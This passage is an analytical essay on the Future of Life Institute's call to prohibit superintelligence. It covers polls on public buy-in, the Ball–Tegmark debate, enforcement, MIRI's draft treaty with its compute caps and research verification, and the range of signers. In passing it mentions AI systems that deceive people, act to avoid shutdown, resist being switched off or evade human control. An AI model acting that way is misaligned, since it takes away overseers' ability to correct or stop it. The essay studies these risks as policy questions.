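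Far more people said "never" about superhuman AI than about expert-level AI, but the share who had bought in was almost the same for both. About one adult in six seems comfortable with AI development however powerful the system is. These people are mostly men, and they are more likely than the general population to work in technology.

Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on their knowledge of what AI can already do. Of those with high scores, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. The questions included whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects whether someone has heard alarming news about AI. This limits how well the result supports FLI by showing that informed people favour caution. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were also unusually common among the bought-in.

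### "Scientific agreement" and "95%"

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) announced poll results three days before the statement. It reported a strong consensus (64%) against developing superhuman AI "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable", or at all. Mowshowitz then wrote that the institute's polling showed 64% agreement with the statement itself.

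Bryson Gillette's category requires someone to confirm that the technology is safe, but it doesn't mention scientists, so that could be a regulator, a court or the company. Nearly half of the 64% wanted no superhuman AI under any conditions. The poll is good evidence that most American adults, after reading a short briefing, oppose building superhuman AI as things stand, but it did not test either of the statement's conditions.

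In his debate with Ball, Tegmark said twice that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, the first time citing a new poll, according to Shapira's transcript. The number appears to count everyone except the 5% in FLI's announcement who wanted AI developed "as quickly as possible". That includes the 16% who were ambiguous and the roughly 11% who wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes. Some of these people may well dislike a race, but the last group favored the same processes that led the companies to race.

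The 5% also depends on how the question was asked. In another part of the survey, respondents could support as many approaches as they liked, and 39% of those with low knowledge scores supported unrestricted development. That group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone amount to almost 6% of all adults.

Tegmark could have made his case without the larger number by saying that 64% want superhuman AI stopped at least until someone shows that it is safe, and that 5% want it as fast as possible.

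### If safety were confirmed

Only 16% of adults would let companies go ahead today, so the buy-in condition is clearly unmet. But the ban also can't end without a scientific consensus, so it would be more useful to know how many people would accept superintelligence once that consensus existed, which none of these polls measured.

FLI's results allow a rough calculation of potential buy-in, which neither FLI nor Bryson Gillette made. If the 34% who wanted confirmation of safety all accepted it when it came, they would join the 16% already bought in, for a total of 50%. If the whole ambiguous group also bought in, the total would be 66%. The same calculation for expert-level AI gives 57% and 79%.

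| Threshold | Superhuman AI, 50% to 66% | Expert-level AI, 57% to 79% |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | fails at the low end, passes at the high end | passes |
| 60% | fails at the low end, passes at the high end | fails at the low end, passes at the high end |
| Two-thirds | fails, by less than a point at the high end | fails at the low end, passes at the high end |
| Three-quarters | fails | fails at the low end, passes at the high end |

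For superhuman AI, the low estimate falls just short of a majority and the high estimate just short of two-thirds, both by less than the margin of error. A threshold above 70% could not be met as long as the 30% who said "never" held to that answer.

The calculation assumes that people would believe the confirmation. One in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and some of them presumably belong to the 34%. But when Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and the companies fourth. About half of adults favoured scientific organisations of some kind. For these people, a scientific consensus might produce buy-in, which would make the two conditions less independent than they look.

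### What changes when the question changes

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute tested a version of the statement's demand on 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The survey, described in the institute's *New Poll* (2026), asked respondents to choose between opposing statements. In one pair, 77% preferred keeping AI under human control and 11% preferred giving it more independence for speed and scale. The format is sensible because it presents an argument for each side.

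In the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, *AI Principles* (2026), respondents only rated their agreement with a prohibition on superintelligence "until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably", followed by the words "with strong public support". Of the respondents, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure.

People tend to agree with statements in polls, and these respondents had just read six pairs in which one side warned about AI. Even so, this principle was the least popular of the five on keeping humans in charge, and the one that the most people were unsure about. FLI had also changed "will be done safely" to "can be done safely", as Team Human later did.

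The item is even less useful on the buy-in condition because it combines both conditions in one sentence. A respondent who wanted scientists to decide without the public could not say so. On a more relevant question, respondents preferred, by 69% to 16%, a statement that said big decisions about AI's role in society "should be guided by the public". But that statement also opposed monopolies and called for sharing AI's benefits, and respondents may have preferred it for those reasons.

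In 2026, other organisations asked about bans using their own wording. The most informative survey is the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Common Dreams reported that in September the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill.

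| Poll | What people judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | ban on superintelligence until scientists agree, with public support | 69% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | no AI "smarter than humans" until companies show they can control it | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | the same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |
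| Data for Progress, September | pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

The third and fourth rows describe the same ban, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was compulsory safety measures. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that support for a ban seems to reflect opposition to having no regulation more than a desire for prohibition.

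That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't fully apply to FLI's statement. The ban in the institute's question covers every system more powerful than today's, including ones that FLI would allow. Two-thirds of respondents instead chose guardrails that would prevent AI from "evading human control", which is most of what people want from a ban on superintelligence. Nobody knows whether companies could deliver guardrails that good, and the question didn't mention this uncertainty.

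FLI's own 2025 poll also didn't show whether respondents preferred slow development or a pause. In it, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both, although a company can't do both at once.

In the first and last rows, a ban with conditions got 69% and a permanent one got 68%, which suggests that people pay little attention to how a ban ends. The two polls differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but most voters don't seem to have noticed the issue behind Ball's objection to "until". In September 2026, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, describing superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and found that 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How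 US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

Broader polls also show caution about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Because these polls are about AI in general, someone who wants ordinary AI to continue more slowly could still want superintelligence never to be built.

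The AI Policy Institute's 42-point swing is the most important result for the buy-in condition. A pollster checking whether the public was ready to lift the ban would have to offer an alternative, such as keeping it forever or waiting five years for more tests. The choice of alternative could easily matter more than whether the threshold was 50% or two-thirds.

### Consent and earlier technologies

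The commenter who doubted that any technology had ever had public buy-in cited the moral panics over cars, television and cellphones as evidence. This sets too strict a standard for buy-in, since a noisy minority can panic about cellphones while most people buy them. But the commenter is right that nobody asked the public in advance. Manufacturers built cars without consulting pedestrians, and people accepted cars individually by buying them.

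Tegmark answered this in his exchange with Ball about liability. Ball argued that companies should be free to release new technology unless they were reckless or grossly negligent, and that people who got hurt could sue. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone was extinct. Ball conceded that liability "does not help you" then, and that rare, enormous risks are a classic reason for governments to act beforehand.

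The argument for consent is that if a technology could kill everybody, permission in advance is the only protection bystanders can have, because nobody would be left to claim damages. Pedestrians never agreed to cars either, but an injured one could at least make a claim. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, made the political version of this point around the launch, when he said that AI companies had chosen the path for everyone else without asking whether people wanted it.

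The best argument for having a second condition is that even a correct estimate of the risk doesn't settle whether people should have to take it. Ball, who puts the danger at close to zero, has less reason to accept this argument, but consent would still matter unless everyone else shared his estimate.

Taken literally, however, the argument requires too much. If each person at risk has to consent, a single refusal is enough to stop everything, and children can't consent at all. Governments routinely impose risks on people who voted against them. People can reasonably claim a share in the decision, through institutions whose leaders they can vote out, but no such institutions exist for a worldwide risk. An American majority would be consenting on behalf of the other 96% of the world's population, many of whom might see little of the profit.

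Keeping the ban also has downsides for people who never agreed to it. In FLI's poll, 58% considered ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Someone with an incurable illness might accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse. The argument from consent therefore supports asking the public rather than assuming they would say no.

### Ball's worry about jobs

Ball thinks that people with a say over AI would use that power to protect their jobs. He asked Tegmark to imagine a regulator staffed with union representatives and other stakeholders. He expected such a group to block a version of GPT-7 that was safe and very good for society but would displace some workers. In his view, industries with something to lose would use the regulator "as a cudgel" against technological change. He also thinks that people exaggerate the threat to jobs. One prediction was that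 AI would eliminate 5 million jobs in ten years, which he called extremely optimistic because the economy normally creates and destroys millions of jobs every year.

Many Americans expect AI to reduce employment. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% said it would lead to more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% expected AI's effect on employment over ten years to be negative and 12% expected it to be positive.

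People can expect job losses without wanting to forbid them. The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, reports that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions are software engineering and manufacturing, which it describes as the two industries already most exposed to AI. This should ease Ball's worry about a veto somewhat for now, but if exposure turns people against automation, a veto will become more likely as AI spreads.

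Tegmark agreed that signers had many different motives. He answered that whether to have safety standards and what to put on the list are separate questions, and that the list could start with a single item about control. This works for a regulator, whose powers Congress can limit, but not for the buy-in condition. FLI required scientists to agree about safety and control but put no limit on the public's reasons, so the public can refuse over jobs, religion or dislike of the companies.

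FLI probably intended the buy-in condition to let people reject superintelligence over jobs. The statement's context paragraph lists "human economic obsolescence" first, ahead of extinction. A system that outperformed everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks could do nearly all office and professional work, and Tegmark told Ball that nobody would be able to earn money once it existed. People who rejected such a system because of jobs would be objecting to its purpose.

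The context paragraph's definition doesn't cover Ball's GPT-7, so the public would have no veto over it. His objection is much stronger against a broad definition like the one Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026. If a ban covered any AI that matched people across many tasks, and lifting it required public approval, workers in a few threatened professions could delay a lot of useful software.

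### A say or a permanent veto

In his closing statement, Ball said that America's founders were "deeply distrustful of raw democratic impulse" and wanted deliberative bodies to balance it. That is a good reason not to base a decision to lift or keep a ban on a recent poll. It is also a reason to let a legislature decide, which the word "buy-in" allows.

The public's power under the condition depends mostly on the threshold. Judging by FLI's numbers, a decision by bare majority after a scientific consensus could go either way, so the public would have a say in the normal sense. If the threshold were 75%, the people who said "never" could keep the ban in place even after everyone else had changed their minds.

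People who answer "never" might also change their minds. It is easy to say "never" about a machine that nobody has built, and opinion on AI has changed quickly before. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, after ChatGPT became famous. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults.

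The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Their average expectation of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed, but individual answers shifted a good deal. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64 for that question and 0.55 for data centres, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. If opinions on superintelligence are about as changeable, a poll could find strong buy-in that has disappeared four months later.

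The statement requires buy-in only when the ban ends. Voters can reverse most laws they regret, but they could not count on reversing this decision after a company had built a superintelligence, particularly one that resisted being switched off. It would therefore make sense to require lasting support beforehand. Sweden does something like this for its constitution, which parliament can amend only by voting for the same text twice, with a general election in between. FLI's wording would allow a legislature to adopt that rule for lifting the ban, but it would also allow the legislature to act on a single favourable poll.

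## The word "prohibition" and the silence on enforcement

The statement's signers call for "a prohibition" without naming a government, treaty or agency to impose it. They also don't say whether it would bind universities and armies as well as companies, or what would happen to anyone who ignored it. Ball thinks that anyone who filled these gaps honestly would end up with a policy few people want. Mowshowitz reports that Ball wrote at the launch that any working version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

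### Ball's argument in six steps

Ball made his case in pieces, partly on X and partly in the debate with Tegmark. Put together, it goes like this:

1. The ban can end only when scientists agree that superintelligence will be safe, so somebody has to study whether it is.
2. Nobody can study that properly without building at least large parts of one.
3. The ban makes such building illegal, so some institution needs an exemption.
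4. The ban has to hold worldwide, because otherwise a country outside it would build superintelligence first. The exempt institution would therefore answer to a group of governments and have no competitors.
5. Those governments already have armies and police.
6. Giving them sole control of superintelligence as well is more dangerous than leaving it to competing companies.

If all six steps hold, a campaign to stop superintelligence would lead governments to build it. Marketing AI Institute quotes Ball as saying that this "sanctioned venue and institution" would be "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". A month later, according to Shapira's transcript, he told Tegmark more mildly that such a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel", could be dangerous.

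The argument does not assume that superintelligence is harmless. Someone who fears that it could cause human extinction could accept every step and conclude that the ban should be permanent.

Krishnan's much cruder name for the text, a "Stop AI" letter, is wrong if taken literally, since the signers would leave ordinary AI alone. But he and Ball also presented a choice between building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible and setting up what Mowshowitz quotes them as calling a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Mowshowitz replied that these can't be the only two options, and that people may reject the first without endorsing the second. He did not describe a third option, though.

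### From a permit to a monopoly

Researchers can learn a good deal from systems well short of superintelligence, so Ball overstates how much anyone would have to build. Even if he is right about that, he has less reason to assume that only one institution would be exempt from the prohibition, because governments forbid plenty of dangerous work and then license several groups to do it.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, until it had decided how to review them. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and let laboratories apply again under a new review process. This conditional ban did not create a monopoly. Tegmark called self-improving AI "digital gain-of-function research" and noted that biologists who do such work need special facilities and advance approval. Dozens of laboratories worldwide operate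 at the highest level of biosafety.

Smallpox is a better example for Ball. Since the 1980s the World Health Organization has allowed only two laboratories to keep the live virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. Governments want more dangerous materials kept in fewer places, and the statement's signers think superintelligence is far more dangerous than smallpox. However, the two laboratories are in rival countries and do not form a cartel.

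Simeon, another defender of the statement, told Ball that countries already ban unsafe technologies without centralizing power. He thought Ball had imagined a scheme far more centralized than it needed to be for safety. The virus experiments support Simeon and smallpox partly supports Ball, so a monopoly seems like a real possibility but not a certainty.

Ball's claim that a ban would need to be worldwide is better supported. The 2014 pause applied only to US federal funding, so laboratories abroad could continue. Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want superintelligence stopped, agree with him. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they estimate that the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch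 up.

Some supporters think countries could mostly comply with a ban out of self-interest. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti founded ControlAI, which drafted the British bill. Tegmark made a similar argument about China, saying that its leaders like control and would never let a company build something that might overthrow them. As evidence, he cited Elon Musk's account of warning senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running their country. Tegmark said China issued its first AI regulations within a month. The story is weak evidence because China had regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022, so these were not its first rules, and because officials rarely write regulations in a month.

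If every government feared superintelligence, each could police its own companies without a global organization with unchecked power. But a president who shared Ball's estimate of a 0.01% risk would mostly see superintelligence as an advantage to gain. Even governments that feared it would want inspectors to verify that the others had stopped. In his introduction to the debate on Cognitive Revolution, Labenz conceded that a ban in one country alone carries competitive risks "that aren't easily hand-waved away".

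### Worse than what?

Ball had called the regime he imagined the worst possible way to build superintelligence, a claim that requires comparing it with the other ways. Alexander asked him why it would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball came closest to giving one in the debate, when Shapira asked about his nightmare scenario. He answered "Basically tyranny" and described a state run by a few people who control a tool of violence, with a legally protected middle class living off its privileges and a large underclass that has little power over its own life. He thought China winning the race would be bad, but it was not his nightmare. He also thinks that many kinds of regulation, including licensing, make tyranny substantially more likely, so his objection also applies to Tegmark's approval scheme.

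A company could also gain the power that Ball doesn't want governments to have. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum user fears "a global, perpetual monopoly on power" if AI laboratories manage to keep a superintelligence under their control. Ball therefore needs a reason to expect competition between companies to last. His objection is strongest if superintelligence turns out fairly weak, as he expects, because several companies could then have one and none could dominate. But that is also the case in which a ban is least necessary. If superintelligence turns out as strong as Tegmark fears, the winner of the race gets that same power.

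Ball treats the armed force of governments as a reason to keep superintelligence away from them. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from the same forum, views that force more favourably. It argues that when a state's monopoly on violence works, force comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn. This is a good defence of governments as enforcers of a ban, but it does not address Ball's concern about governments building superintelligence.

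Ball wants courts to deal with harms first, then industry standards based on experience, and then government standards, over a decade or more. Tegmark asked whether this might come after superintelligence. "Maybe. Yes," Ball replied. This is a large concession, because he had already granted that lawsuits are no help once everyone is dead. It is tolerable only because he thinks the danger is very low.

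### The case for leaving the details out

Alexander mainly argued that a vague statement of values is useful before anyone has a plan, because it shows people that others care about the same thing, and they can then work out specific plans together. The Center for AI Safety summarized the dispute similarly, saying that Ball's side objected to the missing details while Alexander's side valued consensus as a way to get people to develop them.

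Ball partly accepted this. He wrote that a comparison with the abolition of slavery "makes sense, I suppose". Abolitionists could call for an end to slavery without first settling how to end it. But he told Alexander that what Alexander had in mind sounded like an entirely different policy from the one the 30-word statement suggested.

Tegmark gave the example of child labour, arguing that people rightly called for a ban on it before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to regulate, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence and superintelligence are. Mowshowitz accepted both points but doubted that the first was relevant, since the principle is the same.

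A ban on superintelligence would be harder to enforce than a ban on child labour, because an inspector can see a ten-year-old working in a cotton mill but cannot see a superintelligence being developed in a data centre. The history of American child labour law also supports Ball's concern about who would have the authority to enforce a prohibition. Campaigners founded the National Child Labor Committee in 1904, and Congress passed a federal law in 1916. The Supreme Court struck it down two years later, ruling that Congress had exceeded its powers. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, which too few states ratified after opponents warned that Washington would end up regulating chores on family farms. A lasting federal law came only in 1938. Campaigners could choose an age limit without much trouble, but it took decades to settle who had the authority to enforce it.

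In the debate, Tegmark switched to the example of child pornography. He said a critic could have asked whether a child meant someone under 16 or under 18, and that a law can't just say "you know it when you see it". Ball interjected that it can. Tegmark argued that a broad consensus still created the political will for experts to settle the details. Congress used both of his ages, setting the limit at 16 in 1977 and raising it to 18 in 1984. Tegmark called the statement's vagueness "not a bug, but a feature" and hoped that the statement would work the same way, with policymakers like Ball doing the drafting.

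Kokotajlo did not read the statement as a detailed policy, and Mowshowitz said that its purpose was to create common knowledge, which doesn't require asking for any particular policy in the short term. This is the best defence of leaving out the details, because a list of names can show that many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions even if they agree on nothing else.

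The aim of creating common knowledge is a weaker defence of the word "prohibition", because the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence had done that without asking for any law. FLI did ask for one, so readers could reasonably wonder what kind. The vagueness also lets opponents assume the harshest version and attribute it to every signer, which is roughly what Krishnan did. Mowshowitz has complained that critics did the same with the pause letter.

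Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, signed the statement although he would have written a different one. Mowshowitz reports that Soares wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for how people who are nearly alike fight over their differences. Mowshowitz signed for the same reason. Whether the differences are small depends on what each signer thinks the prohibition would be.

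### The trouble with "until"

Ball said that he would have stayed silent if the text had said "never". Mowshowitz suspected that Ball was wrong about himself and would have found something else to object to.

Ball's position makes more sense than it first appears, because a permanent ban would leave governments with no official reason to run a superintelligence project. If the ban lasts only until scientists are satisfied, someone has to do the work of satisfying them, which gives a government project a purpose and a budget. The difference is smaller in practice, because legislatures can repeal even a permanent ban. A government that expected repeal might start preparing in secret, and one that feared cheating abroad would want to understand what to look for.

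Drafters have put softening words into moral demands before. In 1792 Henry Dundas persuaded the House of Commons to add "gradually" to a motion to abolish the British slave trade. The motion passed easily, but the trade continued until 1807. Historians still argue over whether Dundas wrecked the measure or rescued it. The word "until" in FLI's statement attracted people who want superintelligence eventually, but it also prompted FLI's best-known critic to speak out.

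### A ban, a pause or a permit

The statement's supporters disagree about what kind of law it calls for. In FLI's press release, Russell denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense", while Tegmark, as quoted by Hardin, said that "experts want to ban it". The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a post by a couple who had held back from earlier appeals to pause AI, describes it as a call for a pause.

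A pause, a ban and a permit system would be different laws. A pause usually ends on a set date unless somebody extends it, while a ban continues until somebody repeals it. Under a permit system, one company can go ahead as soon as it satisfies the regulator, even if every other company is still waiting.

Tegmark defended a permit system in the debate, and Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the statement itself. The remark was fair, because a ban on everyone until scientists reach a consensus is much stricter than a regulator that approves one product at a time. Ball also said that he might have been open to a text calling for AI companies to give guarantees based on tests of their models, and that it would not have provoked the same "visceral negative reaction". If the statement had included Russell's description, the dispute might have been much milder.

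Ball's objection would have remained, because he thinks that requiring approval in advance locks old assumptions into law. He gave the FDA as an example. Its trials measure average results across large groups of patients, which made sense when doctors thought of cancer as one disease. Researchers now know that cancer differs from patient to patient and want individualized treatments, but the whole industry is organized around the large trials. Ball wants to reform the agency, not abolish it. With AI, he fears that regulators would commit to assumptions before anybody knew enough to choose good ones.

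### A draft of the prohibition

The month after the launch, Scher and his colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed account so far of who would prohibit what, and how, and later presented it at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They quote FLI's statement and aim to describe what such a prohibition "could look like in practice".

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first two members of its Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later. Each member country would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from doing so. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips.

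| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training an AI with fewer than 10^22 computing operations | free |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | forbidden |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-class chips together outside a monitored site | forbidden |
| Research that advances frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to verify | forbidden |

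DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows, and gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Both are 2025 models that anyone can download. People could keep using existing models, and developers of specialized AI such as self-driving software would get exemptions, but nobody could train a more powerful general model. The chip rule would also affect universities and small companies, because 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

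The research ban is the most controversial part, and Scher and his colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea. They include one because better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that takes 16 chips today would take less than one chip in three years. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary people's computers, which the MIRI team considers wrong even if it were possible. A single invention can also speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided roughly two years' worth.

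Intelligence agencies and police would find the existing chips, and inspectors would have physical access to them. Against a country that broke the rules or did not join, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. In the commentary on the treaty text, Scher and his colleagues call a superintelligence built by an outsider "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange" and say it should be "treated accordingly".

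The agreement presents its numbers as best guesses and leaves many details to later annexes. In a follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) concedes that the agreement "does not specify enforcement mechanisms in detail". It obliges each country to prohibit and prevent the research, and he thinks penalties could plausibly include prison. So even the most detailed version of the prohibition leaves governments to decide how to punish people who break it.

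The follow-up lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Some are familiar, such as rewards for whistleblowers and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Others include lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

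The remainder would be hard to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring, so a small group could do a lot of banned research on chips it legally owns. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of this research by the time a treaty takes effect, and they are easier to copy and harder to spot than human researchers.

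### How much of Ball's objection survives

The draft answers one part of the objection well. A ban that lasts only until certain conditions are met does not have to create an official monopoly at the start, because the governments enforcing it would not be allowed to build superintelligence either while it lasted. Different groups could continue safety research on existing models.

The monopoly comes back at the end. Scher and his colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a safety field with years of success behind it and an established consensus that its methods work. Another is the creation of "a globally-monitored AI development project". They mention one project, and it sounds a lot like the sanctioned institution Ball predicted. Global monitoring could make it safer than the version he described, but they don't say who would own it or who could overrule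 its managers. (The public's consent, FLI's second condition, is not on their list.)

Ball's point about unchecked power is also partly right. The United States and China would check each other, since each would send its own people to look for cheating, but smaller countries would have far less protection from the two of them. The draft also supports his prediction that a detailed policy would be unpleasant to sign. Someone who signed FLI's sentence out of concern about chatbots and children might hesitate to endorse lie detector tests for computer scientists.

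Ball and MIRI are closer on enforcement than they seem. Ball told Tegmark that it is very hard to regulate "bits" and that he preferred to control physical bottlenecks, such as the companies that make DNA to order. AI chips are also a physical bottleneck, and MIRI's draft relies on controlling them as much as it can. But its research ban has to regulate bits, and Scher has the least confidence in detecting violations of that ban.

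The MIRI team accepts that governments could abuse these powers but argues that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. They write that if a company builds an obedient superintelligence under current conditions, perhaps one to ten people will control it. This directly answers Alexander's question about doing nothing, and the answer is strong if superintelligence gives its owner decisive power. Ball doubts that it would. On his assumptions, the treaty would create a large surveillance system to prevent a concentration of power that market competition would have prevented anyway.

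### Where the coalition could split

Alexander expected specific plans to follow the statement of aims, and they did. The MIRI draft appeared within weeks, and legislators had bills by the following year. The statement was probably only partly responsible, since Scher had already published on verifying AI agreements in 2024.

Leaving out details helps a coalition when every signer would prefer any likely version of the law to no law. For example, a campaigner who wanted to keep children out of factories until 16 would still have welcomed a limit of 14. But vagueness causes trouble when some signers would rather have no law than the version their allies later write.

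The statement's signers have already begun to divide in this way. Labenz said that he doesn't love the idea of an FDA for AI but "might hold my nose and go for it" if it were the best option available. He would only just accept licensing, the mildest of the serious proposals. Tegmark wants "full steam ahead" on AI tools. The MIRI draft would allow the tools he praised most, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars, but not a better general assistant.

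On Mowshowitz's reading, the ban might hardly affect AI development for the next few years. Scher and his colleagues would immediately stop the training of stronger general models, because nobody can predict which one will be dangerous. Both positions fit the 30-word statement. Krishnan's phrase "Stop AI" poorly describes what Mowshowitz signed. It fits MIRI's draft much better, although even MIRI would keep today's models running.

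A disagreement about AGI also resurfaced quickly. One signer commented under Mowshowitz's post that the ban should cover AGI too, since adding more computers might be enough to turn an AGI into a superintelligence. Another reader replied that there probably wasn't enough agreement on that yet, and that it was outside this statement's purpose. Within weeks, the MIRI team wrote a treaty designed to halt progress before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research.

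FLI need not have published a treaty. Few people would have signed a long technical document, and the list of signers would have lost the breadth that made it worth reading. But the signers have less time to settle their differences than the campaigners against child labour, who spent 34 years on the question of enforcement and still won. Tegmark thinks that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that one mistake could be the last. FLI already emails signers to confirm their signatures, and in the same message it could ask whether they would accept a licensing agency, a cap on training or a ban on research. The answers would show which prohibition they have in mind.

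## The mix of celebrity, religious and populist-right signers

Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon would probably give different answers if FLI asked which prohibition they had in mind. People object to such a mixed list on four grounds: celebrities lack expertise, their fame displaced the scientists in the news, signing beside Bannon lends him standing, and the signers endorsed the same sentence without agreeing on a policy. Ball made part of the last objection. Prominent critics who raised the other three against this statement are hard to find, although the news coverage provides plenty of evidence for the one about fame.

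### Who signed

| Group | Prominent names |
|---|---|
| AI scientists | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley |
| Entertainers and royals | actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt; musicians will.i.am and Kate Bush; Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex |
| Religious figures | Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI; evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim |
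| Populist right | Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now host of the *War Room* podcast; Glenn Beck, a talk radio host |
| Former officials | Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland |
| Business | Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Virgin founder Richard Branson |

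FLI recruited Bannon and Beck partly to reach President Trump's supporters. O'Brien (2025) covered the launch for the Associated Press in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* and saw their names as an appeal to the Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement at a time when Trump's staff wanted fewer limits on AI. Tegmark told O'Brien that arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" but that the criticism had now gone mainstream.

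Wealthy tech donors had earlier spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on groups that urged elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public still ranked that risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. A campaign that wants public support therefore has to include people who are worried about something else.

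### Which names came first

FLI listed scientists first. The headline of Hardin's press release began with "Prominent Scientists", and the line beneath it began with Bengio and Hinton. Bannon and Beck came next, as "leading media voices", ahead of Rice, Wozniak, Branson and the Nobel laureates. The statement's website used a similar order, with Bannon sixth and Beck seventh. Harry and Meghan were not in the press release's opening lines or among the first ten names on the website. Hardin mentioned them further down the release, as "digital safety advocates".

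Of ten news headlines about the launch that referred to particular signers, eight mentioned Harry or Meghan. Five mentioned AI scientists, and only two put the scientists first.

- Editors left the scientists out of the headlines on O'Brien's report, Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* and FBC News' *Prince Harry joins call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). Gizmodo paired Harry with Bannon.
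- The scientists came after someone else in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). They came last in the headline that Fortune gave Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*.
- The scientists led in The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* and in the Marketing AI Institute's roundup.

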